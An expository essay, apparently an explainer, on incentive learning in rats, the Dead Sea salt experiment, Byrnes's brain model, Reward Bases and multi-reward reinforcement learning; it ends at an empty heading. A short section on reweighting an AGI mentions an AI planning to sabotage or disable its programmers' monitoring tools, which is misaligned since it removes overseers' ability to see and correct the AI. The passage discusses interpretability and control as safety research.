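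When the lever started working again, the rats that weren't thirsty pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their own rates in training, whatever their earlier experience. So the drink was worth less to them, but half of them hadn't acted on this until they tasted it.

The rats might have been responding to the cage, where they had received all their drinks, rather than to what the lever produced. To check, Lopez and colleagues trained 24 more rats to earn one drink with a lever and a different one with a chain. Each rat had previously tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they used the lever or chain that had earned the drink they had tried in that state less than the other one. The cage was equally associated with both drinks, so it can't explain the difference.

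The effect also occurs when thirst increases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that weren't thirsty and then made some of them thirsty. Among the 28 rats that learned the task, thirst increased pressing only in those that had drunk the solution while thirsty. A version with two levers gave the same result, but the difference was small and only ten rats completed the training.

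The closest parallel to the salt experiment involves heat. According to Lopez and colleagues, Hendersen and Graham (1979) trained rats in a hot room to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in a cold one. The lamp should have changed from bad to good, as the salt did, but the rats kept avoiding it unless they had already experienced it in the cold.

These results suggest that the rat stores the tradeoff in what it has learned about the drink or the lamp, not in the value of the lever. Lopez's rats first tried the drink in a different cage, before they had learned to press for it. At the test they had to combine knowing that the lever produces this drink with knowing that the drink isn't worth much without thirst. A learner with one stored number for pressing the lever would fail even after the right experience.

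### Two routes to revaluation

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes proposes that bodily need can change behaviour by two routes. Each route corresponds to a different place where need enters the formula for his model, v = F( g(x), p₁(x), …, pₙ(x), b ).

The learned route goes through x, the thought, because a thirsty rat's thoughts include its thirst. Byrnes describes how this would work in rats that have drunk sugar water while thirsty:

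1. The rat drinks sugar water while thirsty. Its valence guess, g, learns that thoughts that combine thirst with sugar water turn out well.
2. Later, while hungry, the rat learns that the lever produces sugar water. This is a fact about the world, which the cortex stores.
3. At the test, the thirsty rat thinks of pressing the lever and getting sugar water. The thought contains both thirst and sugar water, so g is high, the Steering Subsystem defers to it, and the rat presses.

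Without the first step, g has no reason to rate sugar water above pellets for a thirsty rat.

The hardwired route uses b, the bodily state that the Steering Subsystem senses directly. Before the injections, the salt lever triggers a strong prediction of salt, and hardwired circuitry treats that prediction as bad. After the injections, the lever triggers the same prediction, but the circuitry now treats it as good and overrides the valence guess, which is still low. Byrnes thinks evolution had good reason to build in this rule, because an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die first.

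The rats in the sugar-water experiments presumably also have innate circuitry that makes drinking rewarding when they are thirsty, and they know that the lever leads to a drink. On Byrnes's account, the circuitry is in the Steering Subsystem and the knowledge is in the cortex, but the prediction that would connect them doesn't reach the Steering Subsystem.

After extensive training, rats may stop thinking about the outcome at all. Byrnes cites a 1982 study by Adams in which such rats kept pressing a lever even after what it produced had lost its value. Byrnes's explanation is that the thought of pressing had become appealing in itself. If so, the lever does have a stored value of its own, and the rat's current bodily state and its knowledge of the drink have little effect.

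### The lever and the flap

Byrnes still has to explain why a prediction of salt reached the Steering Subsystem when a prediction of sugar water didn't. His main suggestion is that the sugar water was further away in time and in steps. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived just as the lever went back into the wall. In the sugar-water experiments, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the food tray, push open a flap and start drinking. If bodily predictions fade much faster than the valence guess, as Byrnes thinks, a few extra seconds or steps could be enough to lose the prediction of a drink.

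He gives no figures, and he doubts that the brain discounts the future as standard reinforcement learning does. As an illustration, suppose a bodily prediction loses half its strength with each second of delay and the valence guess loses only 2%. For a drink five seconds away, the bodily prediction would have about 3% of its full strength and the valence guess about 90%.

The best evidence for this comes from an accident in one of Balleine's experiments, published in 1992. He was studying rats that pressed a lever or pulled a chain for food, but the rats also had to open a flap to reach the food, and he recorded that too. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full pressed the lever often but didn't go to the food. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but often went to the food. The change in hunger immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap, but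 it affected lever pressing only after incentive learning.

The flap may have smelled of food, in which case nearness in time wasn't the cause. Byrnes says a more careful study in 1995 confirmed the pattern, with incentive learning slightly affecting actions just before the food and affecting earlier ones more.

Salt might also trigger a stronger prediction or a more urgent innate response than sugar water. Other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hunger and thirst can also take effect at once, as in an experiment by Perks and Clifton (1996) that Lopez and Paredes-Olay describe. When the rats were hungry, they preferred a place where they had previously had food, and when they were thirsty, they preferred a place where they had previously had fluid. They didn't need to have consumed either in that state before. Conversely, Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in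 which rats newly short of salt didn't pursue actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it in that state.

### Watermelon in Sicily

Byrnes also uses a story Dickinson tells about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit at the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

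In Byrnes's terms, the distant prospect of watermelon still had a high valence guess, based on many good watermelons and no bad ones. The nausea prediction had changed overnight but only took effect at close range. Gagging then lowered the valence guess, so afterwards Dickinson wouldn't have set out to get watermelon.

In January 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged, the mere idea of watermelon would presumably have made his stomach churn, which is a bodily reaction and not just a low opinion of watermelon. So at least some bodily predictions in humans extend further than the story suggests. Byrnes offers two possible explanations. The brain may have several nausea predictors, some more sensitive than others, and one could train another. Or some brain signals, such as those straight from the nose, may respond only to real things, while others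 also respond to imagined ones. The night of the wine might have trained Dickinson's nausea predictors on the first kind of signal, and the gagging might have trained them on the second.

He still thinks the valence guess reaches further in general. But the correction weakens the inference from incentive learning to a stored tradeoff, because a need for experience doesn't by itself show which prediction the experience changed. If one taste can extend the reach of a bodily prediction, drinking sugar water while thirsty might do the same for a prediction of relief from thirst. The thirsty rat would then press the lever because hardwired circuitry was responding to that prediction, not because g had learned what sugar water is worth to a thirsty animal.

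### Pressing a lever that never gave salt

In *Irrelevant Incentive Learning during Instrumental Conditioning*, Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a solution either with or without sodium. When they later gave the rats an appetite for salt, those trained with sodium pressed faster, although the lever no longer produced anything. Making the rats hungry or thirsty instead didn't have this effect. The rats had to walk to their drink, so a prediction of salt seemed to have reached back to the lever, which at first looks like a counterexample to the idea that bodily predictions fade.

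Their later experiments tested whether it mattered that pressing the lever had produced salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, one group of rats earned access to salt water by pressing and got plain water for free, while the other earned plain water and got salt water for free. Both groups had the same amount of access to each. When the rats became short of salt, the two groups pressed the lever equally often, even though pressing had produced salt for only one of them.

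Byrnes suggests that the cage itself triggered the prediction. The rats were in the cage when they tasted the salt, so there was no delay between the two. A rat short of salt would therefore find almost anything it thought of doing in the cage a little more appealing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

This explanation has trouble accounting for the thirst experiments. Lopez and Paredes-Olay's rats had all their training drinks in the cage, so the cage should have triggered a prediction of drinking. Thirst should then have increased pressing even in rats that had never had that drink while thirsty, but these rats didn't press reliably more than rats that weren't thirsty. Byrnes allows that some bodily predictions are weaker or harder to learn than others, and with only seven rats per group the experiment could have missed a modest increase. He still needs to explain why being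 in a cage can make rats press for salt but not for a drink, when thirst can change which place a rat prefers.

### If the two kinds of prediction differ in reach

If Byrnes is right about how far the hardwired rule reaches, the rule governs an animal's response to salt that is about to arrive, while a long trip to find salt depends on the valence guess. An animal short of salt for the first time might therefore walk past the path to a salt lick but lick eagerly if it came across one.

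Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that had once chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. These reports needn't contradict Byrnes. Wild animals often run short of salt, so the elephants could have eaten the rocks when they needed salt and learned how good the rocks were in that state.

A change to the hardwired rule would also affect some behaviors before others. If a drug made hungry rats indifferent to sugar, they should stop using the flap on the first day but keep pressing the lever until they had tasted the sugar under the drug and found it disappointing.

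### Other explanations of the salt result

Most theories of planning also fail to explain the rats' behavior because, as Robinson and Berridge point out, they take the value of an outcome from past experience. All of the rats' memories of this salt were bad, and knowing that the lever leads to salt doesn't determine how valuable salt is to a rat that is short of it.

A planner could instead apply a hardwired rule to whatever outcome it imagined. This would explain the salt result, but it wrongly predicts that rats would press for sugar water as soon as they became thirsty. The successor representation has the same problem. This method stores how often each future situation is likely to follow from the present one and multiplies these expected visits by the current rewards. Millidge and colleagues object that both methods require a lot of computation and probably a cortex, while fruit flies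 adjust to their needs without one. This shows that a simpler mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that rats use it.

Berridge returned to the salt result in a 2014 theoretical paper with Peter Dayan, which divides learning into "model-based" and "model-free" kinds. Byrnes objects that "model-based" lumps together a planner in the cortex, which learns how the world works, and an innate rule such as "if short of salt and about to taste salt, approve", which predicts nothing. The distinction matters for the question of where the exchange rate sits, because only the first is learned.

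Byrnes and Berridge otherwise agree that the signal brings up something specific to salt and that the brain evaluates it afresh according to need. But Byrnes puts the rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem, while Robinson and Berridge stress a network that includes the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The salt lever and the new need together raised Fos by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, well above the effect of need alone. This shows that the signal and the need interact, but the accumbens could be responding to an evaluation made elsewhere.

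Byrnes's alternative explanation is that the valence guess generalised from mild salt shortages in everyday life. This kind of accidental learning does seem to happen. Shipley and Colwill (1996) found that thirsty rats favoured the action that earned sugar water without any special experience, but they used an 8% solution, whereas Lopez and colleagues had used 20%. Lopez and Paredes-Olay suggest that the rats couldn't fully tell the 8% solution from plain water, which they had often drunk while thirsty. Byrnes reports that Dickinson and Balleine also found an immediate switch with a more dilute solution.

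But if the rats' valence guess already reflected learning that salt is good for an animal short of it, rats newly short of salt should also pursue actions that lead to salt only after a few steps. In the earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge cite, they didn't. This counts against generalisation and in favour of a separate prediction of salt.

### What would separate them

Another rival explanation is hard to test because two differences always occur together in these experiments. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, distinguish learning that a signal comes before an outcome (Pavlovian learning) from learning that an action produces it (instrumental learning). They hold that bodily needs directly change an animal's response to signals, but change its choice of actions only through incentive learning. On this view, the results differed because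 the salt lever was a signal and the sugar-water lever was a means to an end, not because of distance. The flap result doesn't decide between the two views, because Lopez and Paredes-Olay also treat going to the food tray as a response to signals.

The salt experiment used a signal with an immediate outcome, and the sugar-water experiments used an action with a delayed one. Testing an action with an immediate outcome and a signal with a delayed one would help separate the effects of these two differences. In the first test, thirsty rats could press one lever for a mild salt solution and another for a similar drink without sodium, each delivered straight into the mouth. In the second, a lever could appear and disappear half a minute before the salt arrived. The researchers would then make the rats need salt and test them without any liquid.

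| Explanation | Action with immediate salt | Signal with delayed salt |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily predictions fade with distance (Byrnes) | Rats switch at once | Little or no switch |
| Needs act directly on signals only (Dickinson and Balleine) | Rats must taste the salt first | Rats switch at once |
| Planning with a hardwired rule | Rats switch at once | Rats switch at once |

Rats learn poorly when there is a gap between a signal and its outcome, so a test with a delayed signal needs to check that they learned what the signal meant. If they avoided it before the injections, they must have learned this, and a failure to switch would be informative.

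To rule out generalisation, researchers could raise rats on sodium delivered directly into the stomach, so that they never tasted salt or ran short of it. If these rats still rushed to the salt lever the first time they needed salt, everyday experience couldn't be the reason.

The two routes should also involve different changes in the brain. If the hardwired response changes, the neurons that predict salt should fire in much the same way before and after the injections, and only the circuits that respond to them should change. If the learned prediction changes, the predicting neurons themselves should fire differently. *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (2009), a post on Deric Bownds's MindBlog, summarises recordings by Berridge and collaborators from the ventral pallidum, which is involved in motivation. Neurons there fired at a signal for sugar, but began firing at one for intense salt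 only when the rats became short of salt for the first time. This fits either route, because these neurons may receive signals that already combine the prediction with the need. Recording from the cells that predict salt would be much more informative, but researchers would first have to identify them.

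## Separate predictions weighted by current need

The rats in the salt experiment seem to have predicted salt separately from how much they disliked it. One simple design that would allow this is to predict each type of reward separately and multiply each prediction by how much the body currently needs that reward.

Byrnes proposed a version of this in January 2021 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He wanted programmers to be able to change an AI's goals without waiting for it to relearn. In April 2022, Millidge and colleagues released the first version of Reward Bases, which uses almost the same mathematics to explain hunger and thirst in animals.

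### Why fixed weights make no difference

Millidge and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum:

r(s) = Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s)

Here rᵢ is the amount of one type of reward, such as food or water, and mᵢ is its drive weight, such as the animal's current hunger or thirst. The symbol Σ means "add up over all the types". The animal learns a separate value function Vᵢ for each type, using that type's own prediction error. When it has to choose, it adds up the predictions using its current weights:

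V(s) = Σ mᵢ Vᵢ(s)

If the weights never change, this total is the same as the value that an ordinary learner finds from the summed reward. The value of a state is the average of all the reward that follows, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = E[ r(s) + γ r(s′) + γ² r(s″) + … ]

= E[ Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s) + γ Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s′) + γ² Σ mᵢ rᵢ(s″) + … ]

= Σ mᵢ E[ rᵢ(s) + γ rᵢ(s′) + γ² rᵢ(s″) + … ]

= Σ mᵢ Vᵢ(s)

E stands for the average over everything that might happen if the animal keeps to its policy. The second line replaces each reward with its weighted sum. The third line moves the weights outside the average, which is allowed because they are constant and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each remaining average is Vᵢ by definition.

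The two learners also agree along the way. Multiplying each type's correction by its weight and adding up the results gives:

Σ mᵢ ΔVᵢ(s) = α [ r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The right-hand side is the ordinary temporal-difference correction. If both learners start from zero and have the same experiences, their totals match after every step, so nobody could tell them apart by their behavior. The match is exact if the learners store a separate number for each state. In a neural network, it is only approximate because the predictions share connections and can interfere with one another.

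### When the hungry rat becomes thirsty

Suppose a rat can press a lever or pull a chain, and either action ends the trial. The rat has learned to predict that the lever gives 4 units of food and 1 of water, and that the chain gives 1 unit of food and 3 of water.

| State of the rat | Weight on food | Weight on water | Total for lever | Total for chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 1 | 0.2 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
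| Thirsty | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 |

The rat switches to the chain on its first thirsty trial, although none of its four predictions has changed. The ratio of the two weights sets the exchange rate between food and water. A hungry rat treats one unit of food as worth five units of water. It would switch to the chain once the weight on water rose above 1.5 times the weight on food.

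A scalar learner trained while hungry has stored only total values, 4.2 for the lever and 1.6 for the chain. When it becomes thirsty, it still prefers the lever, which now gives a reward of 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the lever's stored value falls to 3.0, then 2.4, then 2.1, and levels off at 1.8. That is still above the chain's 1.6, so a learner that always chose the higher value would press the lever forever. To relearn, it has to try the chain sometimes. One pull, with a reward of 3.2, would raise the chain's stored value to 2.4.

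A scalar learner could also treat thirst as part of the situation and learn that the chain is good when the animal is thirsty. Byrnes's valence guess does this. Millidge and colleagues see three problems. The animal has to learn how thirst affects value, which Reward Bases takes as given. It also has far more situations to learn about, since 36 squares in a room and three needs with ten levels each make 36,000 combinations. And an animal that learned this way couldn't know what an outcome is worth in a bodily state it has never been in, though the rats in the salt experiment apparently did.

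### Separate predictions aren't enough

Separate predictions make an animal flexible only if it also applies the weights at the right point. Millidge and colleagues discuss an earlier model that has one value function per type of reward but weights the rewards during learning and then adds up the values.

In this model, a hungry rat would store 4 for the lever's food and 0.2 for its water, and 1 for the chain's food and 0.6 for its water. The totals would still be 4.2 and 1.6 after the rat became thirsty, so it would keep pressing the lever. The rat has learned a vector, but each number already includes the old weight, so the rat would have to relearn much as a scalar learner does. Reward Bases avoids this by storing amounts of food and water and applying the weights only when the rat chooses.

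### The simulations

Millidge and colleagues first tested the model in a 6 × 6 grid with three objects, each giving a different type of reward. For each type, the square with the matching object was worth 5 and every other square was worth −0.1. Two simulated agents moved at random for 1,000 steps, one learning from the total reward and the other learning a separate value for each type.

With all the weights set to 1, the second agent's three value functions added up to exactly what the first agent had learned. This match illustrates the algebra and isn't independent evidence for the model. Changing the weights to 1, 0.5 and 0 immediately gave the second agent new values for the whole grid, with the third object worth nothing.

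They then simulated the salt experiment. The agent learned to predict how much salt followed the salt lever. The weight on salt was −1, so a correct prediction of 1 unit gave the lever a value of −1. To represent the injections, they changed the weight to 0.5. The lever's value rose at once to 0.5, while an ordinary temporal-difference learner still valued it at −1. The sugar lever's value did not change, which roughly matched the results in real rats.

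Reward Bases doesn't need the bonus in Robinson and Berridge's formula, because the agent stores an amount of salt and the weight can change sign. But Millidge and colleagues chose the figure of 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the simulation shows that the model can produce an instant reversal but doesn't show that it can predict the reversal's size.

In the last of these tests, the agents started from random squares in a similar room and had to reach whichever object was currently valuable. From time to time a different object became the valuable one. The test compared them with the successor representation, which stores expected visits to each square instead of expected rewards.

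Both methods adapted quickly and performed about equally well, while the ordinary learner had to start again after each change. Both methods still needed some retraining, which Millidge and colleagues put down to how little of the room the agents had experienced.

The main difference was memory. Reward Bases stored 108 numbers (36 × 3), while the successor representation stored 1,296 (36 × 36). The gap grows with the size of the room, and with 10,000 squares the figures would be 30,000 and 100 million.

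Millidge and colleagues show that their model is a compressed successor representation. It stores the expected visits multiplied by each type of reward, but not the visits themselves, which limits what it can adapt to. If one corner of the room began to give electric shocks, an agent with a successor representation could work out the effect on every square as soon as it knew about the shocks. A Reward Bases agent with predictions only for the three objects would have to learn about shocks from scratch. Millidge and colleagues think this limitation matters little for animals, whose needs change often but within a familiar range.

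### What sets the weights

Millidge and colleagues give their simulated agents the weights directly. For animals, they suggest that each weight could be proportional to the body's ideal level of something minus its actual level. If the ideal salt level were 10, a rat at 12 would have a weight of −2 and a rat at 5 would have a weight of +5. This would work even if the rat had never been short of salt before. They think this calculation could be hardwired, perhaps in the hypothalamus.

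They also think the brain might learn the right weights for more abstract rewards, such as money. So even if their model is correct to separate the exchange rate from the predictions, the exchange rate isn't necessarily innate.

A weight also can't express everything about a need, because with a fixed positive weight, a larger meal would always be better. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theory in which the reward from a meal is the amount by which it reduces a drive, where the drive depends on how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the drive equals that distance. A rat that is 4 units short of food and eats 3 gets a reward of 3. A rat that is only 1 unit short and eats the same meal ends up 2 units over, so its drive rises from 1 to 2 and its reward is −1.

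Models of this kind can also explain why being deprived of one thing makes other things less rewarding. But Millidge and colleagues point out that these models learn a single overall value, so they have to relearn it when needs change.

The experiments with thirst are a bigger problem for Reward Bases. Lopez and colleagues trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink, so the rats had every chance to learn how much drink it produced. Reward Bases predicts that once the rats were no longer thirsty, the weight on drink would fall and all of them would press less. Only the rats that had already tried the drink when they weren't thirsty pressed less.

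Reward Bases may still correctly describe how animals respond to signals or to rewards that are about to arrive, as in the salt experiment. Millidge and colleagues don't claim it is the only mechanism, and they accept that mammals may also plan.

### Reweighting an AI

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes expects an AGI's reward to be the sum of many parts that mean different things to its programmers. One part might reward it for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's.

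If the programmers decided that one part of the reward was a mistake, they could remove it, but an AI with a single learned value would keep acting on the old value until experience corrected it. Byrnes would be surprised if anyone could train an early AGI from scratch in less than a year, so he doesn't think starting again is acceptable. He compares the problem to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

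He illustrates the delay by imagining an alien that deletes someone's desire to be admired by people they look up to. The person keeps telling jokes until they have found several times that the laughter no longer feels good. Other habits take longer to fade. The person may have become a football fan because it helped them fit in, without realising it. Fitting in has to lose its appeal first, and then being a fan, before they stop watching football.

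Byrnes proposes giving the AI each part of the reward separately and having it learn a value for each. The AI adds up these values whenever it compares options. It also adds up the prediction errors and uses the total to train its policy, as before.

Byrnes says that learning separate values does not by itself change what the AI does. As with the rat whose weights never change, the separate values add up to the value the AI would have learned anyway. Its behavior can change when someone alters a weight. If the programmers set the weight on one part of the reward to 0, the AI immediately evaluates its options as if that part had never existed. Byrnes also suggests replacing the sum with a different rule, such as taking the lowest of the separate values.

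This works better for removing a reward than for adding one. If the programmers realise that they should have rewarded honesty, the AI has no prediction of honesty for the new weight to multiply. It has to learn one, and until it does, its behaviour lags as it would in an ordinary learner. To avoid this lag, the programmers would need to guess in advance which rewards they might later want and have the AI predict them with a weight of 0.

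Byrnes later added a valence guess to his model of the brain, and this would also slow the response. The guess is learned from past verdicts, so it reflects the old weights until new verdicts correct it. An AI built on the later model would respond at once only when it overrode the guess.

### What inspection would add

Byrnes also wanted separate values to make the AI easier to understand. If programmers find that an AI is thinking about its own thought processes, it might be planning to sabotage their monitoring tools, or it might be improving its reasoning in a way they would approve of. They couldn't tell which from a single high value. With separate values, they could at least see which rewards the AI expected from the thought.

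The predictions still wouldn't show how the AI expected to get the rewards. An AI that planned to disable the monitoring tools so that it could carry out yesterday's command might score as high for following that command as one that planned to carry it out honestly. Byrnes hopes only to make this part of the system at least slightly useful for understanding what the AI is doing, and doesn't expect a complete solution.

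*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes software agents with much the same design. It found that the size of a prediction can be a misleading measure of a reward's influence, because a reward may contribute a lot to the total without affecting the agent's choice. The paper therefore measures influence by removing the reward from the total and seeing how far the agent's preferred action changes.

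This is useful because a reward can make up most of an option's total without influencing the choice. Suppose the hungry rat also expects 20 units of rest after using either the lever or the chain. Rest is now by far the largest part of both totals, but the rat would still prefer the lever if rest were removed. If food were removed instead, the rat would switch to the chain, because the chain's water contributes 0.6 and the lever's only 0.2.

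Byrnes guessed that separate values would add only a few percent to the computation needed to run the AI, because giving a neural network 20 outputs instead of one adds few connections. He thought the network might even learn more accurately. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether separate predictions made their agents perform worse, but they didn't test his figure.

On eight simulated tasks, a naive version did significantly worse than the standard algorithm it was based on. The standard algorithm makes two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one, to avoid being too optimistic. Suppose one estimate is 4 for food and 1 for water, and the other is 2 for each. The totals are 5 and 4, so the algorithm should use 4. The naive version took the lower figure for each reward and then added them, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 and makes the agent too pessimistic.

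MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this and also reduced the interference between predictions during training. The improved version did slightly better on average than the standard algorithm, although its scores varied more. Byrnes was right that the design is practical, but avoiding a loss of performance took some work.

### Why the policy lags behind

Changing the weights changes how an AI evaluates its options, but it doesn't immediately change which options occur to it. In Byrnes's proposal, the policy has learned from the total under the old weights and adapts only gradually.

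After the alien's visit, the person would still think of jokes and sometimes tell one out of habit. But when they considered telling one, they would find the idea unappealing and drop it. Byrnes thinks the design would probably still be effective as one part of a system for controlling an AGI, although he expects it to help only at the margin. An AGI is mainly dangerous when it comes up with clever new plans, and he believes it would almost certainly have to evaluate such plans before acting on them.

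Changing a weight changes behavior immediately only if the AI uses its values to choose actions. The simulated animals in Reward Bases do this, choosing directly from the weighted totals. In the agents that MacGlashan and colleagues built, a separate network chooses the actions, and the values are used only to train it. Changing a weight in one of these agents after training wouldn't affect its behavior until it was trained further.

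The lag also makes it easier to stop an AI from doing something than to get it to do something new. If a rat has been hungry for so long that pulling the chain no longer occurs to it, becoming thirsty raises the value of an option it never considers, and it may still prefer the lever to doing nothing.

Byrnes considered having the AI learn several policies as well as several values. He rejected the idea because it would require several times the resources, and because he saw no obvious way to blend policies when the weights were intermediate.

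### The planning objection

A reader objected that only an AI without a model of the world adapts slowly. An AI that can plan would imagine telling the joke, see that admiration is now worth nothing, and immediately choose something else. The reader added that psychologists use this difference to find out whether a mouse is planning. If the reward at the end of a maze changes, a mouse that plans can change its route immediately, while one that doesn't has to reach the end several times first.

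Byrnes replied that he didn't exactly agree, mostly because "model-based" and "model-free" each cover too many different things. He didn't pursue the argument because he had come to believe that the brain already does something similar to what he was proposing.

The objection is right about an AI that can follow every plan through to its rewards. But planning that far is often impractical, so many planning systems look a limited number of steps ahead and use a learned value for everything beyond that. If that value is a single number, it still includes the old weights. An AI that looked ten steps ahead would see that a joke had become pointless, but it might keep building a reputation that was useful only for winning admiration years later. With a separate learned value for each reward, it could apply the new weights to the distant future too.

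Planning also requires a way to compare different rewards. A rat that imagines getting 4 units of food and 1 of water from the lever still has to decide how much each is worth to it now, and it could use the same weights as an animal using Reward Bases.

Other readers told Byrnes that researchers had already worked on similar ideas. They recommended successor features in particular, a method that learns to predict several features of what will happen and weights them according to the current goal. One reader said the method dealt specifically with Byrnes's problem of slow adaptation.

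### When the weights hold the whole exchange rate

In the example of the lever and the chain, the learner only predicts food and water, and the weights alone determine the tradeoff between them. This division holds only if the predictions don't already include a tradeoff.

Forecasts of separate rewards can be weighted by need and added up only if they all assume the same future behaviour. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about two-legged walking robots, contrasts this with an earlier design in which each forecast assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for that one reward. Adding up forecasts from the earlier design can count both the best meal and the best drink for a rat that can only have one of them.

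To match an ordinary learner with fixed weights, the forecasts must also discount the future at the same rate. Suppose a rat discounts food by a factor of 0.9 per step and water by 0.5, and gives them equal weights. Four units of either are worth the same if they arrive immediately. Two steps away, the food is worth 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 and the water is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the exchange rate depends on distance as well as the weights. Millidge and colleagues think different discount rates are quite likely in practice, since people discount money much more slowly than food or water. Their model can use different rates, but it then no longer matches the ordinary learner.

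Animals seem most likely to break the condition that need should affect choice but not learning. Millidge and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish preferred a stimulus they had first met while hungry to an equally tasty one they had first met while full. In another experiment, animals trained while full later showed dopamine responses as if they had never learned that a signal meant food.

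To account for such results, Millidge and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which need changes the speed of learning. This version multiplies the learning rate for each type of reward by the square of that reward's weight, so a strong negative weight also speeds up learning. This is how the simulated rats could learn about salt while they disliked it.

In this version, the hungry rat would learn about food at the full learning rate of 0.5 but about water at only 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. After trying the lever and the chain ten times each, it would predict food almost perfectly, but its predictions for water would have reached only about 18% of their correct values. If it then became thirsty, its total would be about 0.98 for the lever and 0.75 for the chain, so it would still choose the lever.

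After 18 tries at each option, the rat's water predictions would be accurate enough for it to switch its choice as soon as it became thirsty. Before then, it would undervalue water even with the right weights, because it was hungry when it learned.

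## Software agents with a separate learner for each reward

Need can bias an animal's predictions even if it doesn't affect how fast the animal learns. A rat's prediction of water assumes some future behaviour, which depends on how the rat weighs water against everything else. So even a prediction of water alone can depend on a tradeoff between water and food. Programmers who build agents with one learner per reward have met this problem in two forms, and their fixes for one often don't fix the other.

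### The water exit that a hungry rat never takes

Suppose a simulated rat can enter one of two rooms. Room A has two exits, one leading to 10 units of food and the other to 10 units of water, and the rat can take only one exit. Room B offers 6 units of water. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

The rat learns while it is hungry and not at all thirsty, so its drive weights are 1 for food and 0 for water. It tries everything a few times and then settles on the food exit whenever it is in room A. It learns to predict 10 food and 0 water for entering room A, and 0 food and 6 water for entering room B.

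Then the rat becomes thirsty and is no longer hungry, and the weights swap. The total is now 0 for room A and 6 for room B, so the rat goes to room B and gets 6 units of water, although it could have had 10 in room A.

The new weights are right, and every prediction was accurate when the rat learned it. But the prediction of 0 for water in room A reflects the rat's habit of choosing food there, which came from its old weights. If the thirsty rat wandered into room A, it would take the water exit at once, because the predictions for the exits don't depend on any later choice.

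This rat needs new experience before it stops passing room A, even though it has not stored one overall value for the room. A failure to switch at once is therefore weaker evidence for a single stored value than it looks.

Experience fixes the problem but makes the food prediction less accurate. With a learning rate of 0.5, one accidental visit to room A while thirsty raises the room's water prediction from 0 to 5, and a second raises it to 7.5, above room B's 6. The same two visits lower room A's food prediction from 10 to 2.5, because the rat left by the water exit both times. When the rat is next hungry, it will prefer a room with 3 units of food to room A, which could still give it 10.

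### Predictions that assume sole control

One way around this is for each learner to predict what the rat would get if the rat pursued that learner's reward and nothing else. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, does exactly this when it runs separately for each reward. After the rat takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the update for reward i is:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

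The term with "max" is the highest prediction for reward i among all the actions a′ available in the new state, whichever one the rat then takes. The food learner predicts 10 for entering room A, because the food exit is there. The water learner also predicts 10 if the rat has tried the water exit often enough to learn what is behind it, even if the rat has spent weeks leaving by the food exit. A rat that suddenly becomes thirsty will then go straight to room A and get 10 units of water.

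Separate learners can lead to a bad choice when both needs matter. Suppose the rat is equally hungry and thirsty, and the alternative to room A is room C, which gives both 7 units of food and 7 of water, for a total of 14. Room A has a total of 20, because the food learner's estimate assumes the rat will take the food exit and the water learner's assumes it will take the water exit. The rat enters room A but can take only one exit, so it gets 10 units instead of 14.

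The rat will make the same mistake tomorrow, because only the total was wrong and no learner in this design predicts the total. When the rat steps into room A, the room has a food exit worth 10 to the food learner and a water exit worth 10 to the water learner, as predicted, so neither learner has an error to correct. Whichever exit the rat then takes also gives exactly what both learners predicted for that exit.

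*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which calls this kind of prediction "egocentric", traces the problem to the order of two operations. The rat adds up the best outcome for each reward, when it should find the best sum:

Σ max Qᵢ ≥ max Σ Qᵢ

In room A the left-hand side is 10 + 10 = 20, and the right-hand side is the larger of 10 + 0 and 0 + 10, which is 10. The two sides are equal if all the learners agree on the best action. The more they disagree, the larger the overestimate can be.

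It can even make an agent stay put forever. The same paper describes an agent with two learners, one for each reward, that can fetch either reward or stay put. Say that the rewards are food and water, each is worth 10, taking either one ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The learners' values for fetching the food add up to 10. If the agent stays put, the food learner predicts food on the next step and the water learner predicts water, each worth 9 after discounting, for a total of 18. The agent therefore stays put, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it never fetches either reward. With two equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5.

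### Learning from what the whole agent does

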